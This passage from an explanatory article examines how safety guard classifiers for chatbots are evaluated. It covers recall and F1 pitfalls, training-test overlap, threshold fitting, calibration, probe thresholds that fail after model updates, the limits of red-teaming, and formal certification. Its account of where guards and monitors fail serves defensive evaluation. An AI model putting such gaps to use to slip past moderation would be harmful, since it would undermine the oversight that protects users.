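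A guard that has learned little can even get a higher average than a more useful one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on 27 categories of risk based on the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478, with category scores from 0.053 to 0.821. The smallest Llama Guard 3 averaged slightly higher, at 0.504, but all its category scores were between 0.466 and 0.545. If about half of the texts in each category are harmful, flagging texts at random would give similar scores. Llama Guard 2 is clearly the better choice for some of these risks, though it is nearly useless for others.

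*Safety-Flag* (2026) ranks models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts, and shows that this ranking does not distinguish missed harmful content from false alarms. GPT-5.4-mini scored competitively but missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B came last because it flagged almost everything.

Ranking guards by recall, the share of harmful texts they catch, only works if they have similar false positive rates, because a guard that flagged every text would have 100% recall. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guards on 79,331 texts and treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm. The guard with the highest recall, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 84% of the harmful texts.

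### Familiar test texts

A guard can also score well because its training data included the test examples or very similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guards on public prompts and newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new prompts, while Granite Guardian's fell by only 6.5 points. The study suggests that overlap with training data may explain such drops. Granite Guardian's small drop shows that the new prompts weren't too hard for every guard, but they may have fitted its policy better than Qwen3Guard's.

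In *GuardNet* (2026), a widely used detector's F1 fell even further, from 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data to 0 on unfamiliar prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the detector is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, and the new test consists largely of plain requests, half of them harmful. Flagging none of those requests might have been correct under the detector's own policy.

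Outsiders often can't check whether a guard's training data overlaps with the test set. For example, *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard only as "in-house". Newly written test texts are the best protection against overlap, provided their labels follow the policy the guard is supposed to enforce.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that small classifiers matched much larger guards on current attack benchmarks, including datasets the classifiers hadn't been trained on. This could mean that public data already covers most attacks well, or that the benchmarks are too similar to one another to show what the larger guards can do.

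### A new threshold for every benchmark

Developers can raise F1 by choosing the best threshold separately for each test set, using the labels of the same texts they report results on. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures the effect for a classifier that detects misbehaviour by AI models. These are the median F1 scores on 31 benchmarks:

| How the threshold was chosen | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for every benchmark | 0.706 |
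| Fitted to ten labelled examples from each benchmark | 0.793 |
| Fitted to half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, then reversed | 0.822 |
| Fitted to the test examples themselves | 0.849 |

An operator with labelled examples from its own service could expect roughly the second or third score. The fourth requires knowing the correct answers in advance. However, on six benchmarks the fitted threshold did worse than a threshold of 0.5, by up to 0.156.

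Some classifiers are much more sensitive to the choice of threshold than others. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that F1 barely changed across a wide range of thresholds for some hate-speech detectors, but dropped sharply outside a narrow range for others. An operator who can't test many thresholds may get poor results from a detector of the second kind.

### Tests for over-blocking

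XSTest and OR-Bench help find shortcuts, but a guard's false positive rate on their harmless requests doesn't predict its rate on ordinary traffic. An evaluation needs both rates and recall.

Small differences on XSTest mean little because it has only 250 harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.0% for its guard, compared with 4.8% for the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. These rates correspond to 10 and 12 requests.

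### Can an operator trust the score as a probability?

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 verdicts with 95% confidence and 160 of them are correct. Its accuracy on these texts is 80%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages such gaps after sorting the texts into groups by confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of texts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

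*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely nine guards' confidence matched their accuracy on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, for MD-Judge. Many verdicts had a confidence above 90%, often higher than the guards' accuracy justified.

On a set of attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% for requests but a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the calibration error. If both figures come from the same verdicts, most of the calibration error must be underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its scores implied.

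The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the guard's log-odds by a constant, which makes scores less extreme without changing their order. On requests, it reduced WildGuard's average error only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another correction, which estimates a guard's bias from its response to a blank text, lowered most guards' error on requests but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

Good calibration on a test set may not last in service, either. On a balanced test set, a calibrated score of 90% means that nine harmful texts get that score for every harmless one. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful in service and nothing else changes, the ratio of harmful to harmless texts with that score becomes nine to 999, so the true probability of harm is about 0.9%.

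Even a poorly calibrated score can help an operator choose texts for human review. *Safety-Flag* reports that when people reviewed the half of the texts that a model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell, though by much more for some models than for others.

### Retesting after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how 16 real updates to public models affected activation probes with fixed thresholds. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through the updated model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

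AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons, although the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them. It was almost useless as a warning because it measures how well a guard ranks prompts, and an update can preserve that ranking while making the old threshold unsuitable.

The repair needs no new labels if the operator has kept a set of harmless prompts. Running these through the updated model and setting a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. But the stored prompts must actually be harmless. If ten of 1,000 are harmful and have very high scores, they use up the entire 1% allowance for false positives. In Shire and Kim's tests, probes whose thresholds were reset on such data caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

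### What red-teaming can establish

In red-teaming, people try to get forbidden content past a guard and change their approach when it blocks them. A fixed set of old attacks can't test how well a guard withstands someone who learns from its verdicts.

A successful attack proves that a guard has a weakness. Failed attacks are harder to interpret because they aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try. Even after 10,000 failures, someone with a new idea may still succeed. The number of hours spent attacking the guard gives a rough idea of how hard it is to beat for people with similar skills and access.

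The result also applies only to the system that people attacked. Anthropic's bug-bounty result, for example, applies to the prototype and not to the later, more permissive system.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Attack Atlas* (2024) points out that a guard on requests blocks any apparent attempt, while another kind of detector might block only attacks that work. A request that gets past the guard may still produce a useless answer, so counting every one as a successful attack would exaggerate the danger.

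### An attempt at formal guarantees

Testing covers only the texts someone has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead tried to prove that a guard flags every point in a region of its activations. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and recorded each one's final-layer activations on 10,000 toxic texts. Each classifier scores these activations the same way a linear probe does.

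The team drew a box around the activations of the toxic texts, with a lowest and a highest value for each activation. The lowest score anywhere in the box is:

lowest score = σ(b + Σ min(w(*i*) × low(*i*), w(*i*) × high(*i*)))

If this is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The proof is exact and takes very little computation.

But a box can fail even when the classifier flags every text used to draw it. For example, suppose two activations have weights of 2 and −1, and b is zero. Two toxic texts with activations (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score σ(2), or 0.88. The smallest box around them also contains the point (1, 4), which scores σ(−2), or 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails because of that point, although there may be no text with those activations.

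Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes and lower thresholds. They regard this as proof of "safety holes". However, they also found that some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. Any box that contains such a text must fail, so running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the problem.

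Their second method fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts' activations and calculates how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. The team did this for two thresholds. The standard one gave the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate on a test set, and the cautious one was low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in that set. The false alarms below follow from the precision and recall that the team reports:

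| Classifier | Certified share, standard threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless texts | Certified share, cautious threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. BERT reaches 100% by flagging 59% of the harmless texts. These texts come from a hate-speech dataset, so ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a rate anywhere near 59% would make a guard unusable.

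The certified share is also a share of the fitted distribution, not of all harmful texts. It means little if real texts don't follow that distribution, and it doesn't account for harms missing from the 10,000 examples, such as help with weapons. The proof covers only the classifier's final step, so it can't show which texts would produce activations inside the region.

### Guards as judges of other models

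Researchers often use a guard to count a chatbot's harmful answers, so the guard's errors become errors in their results. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The guard flags about 9% of the answers. If a change in the chatbot's style raises the guard's false positive rate to 40%, the guard flags 42.5%, although the chatbot is no more harmful than before.

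In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on ordinary tasks, asked them 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The harmfulness rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after it was trained on multiple-choice science questions. But models trained on this task often answered the harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers "unsafe".

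Llama Guard may have been reacting to the question. When Liu, Huang and colleagues gave it blank answers, which are harmless whatever the request, it assigned "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after a safe request but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. All the questions in the fine-tuning study were harmful, so a judge with this bias would flag many of the answers regardless of their content.

Such errors can also exaggerate the benefits of a safety method. A fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety reduced the Qwen model's harmfulness rate from 48.7% to 4.5%. It also made the answers more coherent, so some of that drop may have come from Llama Guard misclassifying fewer of them.

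The results also depended on the test questions. After training on mathematics problems, a Llama model seemed safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, to reveal incoherent answers. Human checks of a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each version of the chatbot would be more reliable, because a guard can also misjudge a fluent answer.

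### What an evaluation should state

- The policy behind the labels, and how many test labels a review found to be wrong.
- The threshold, and the data that the evaluators used to choose it.
- Recall and the false positive rate at that threshold, with the number of texts, for each category of harm and each language.
- The expected precision for the share of harmful texts in the service's traffic.
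- Separate false positive rates for ordinary requests and for harmless ones that look harmful.
- Recall on the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer.
- Any known overlap between the test texts and the guard's training data.
- For red-teaming, the hours spent, the attackers' skills and access, the definition of success, and the false positive rate of the system they attacked.
- Where someone has compared activations with verdicts, how many misses were enforcement failures and how many remain unexplained.
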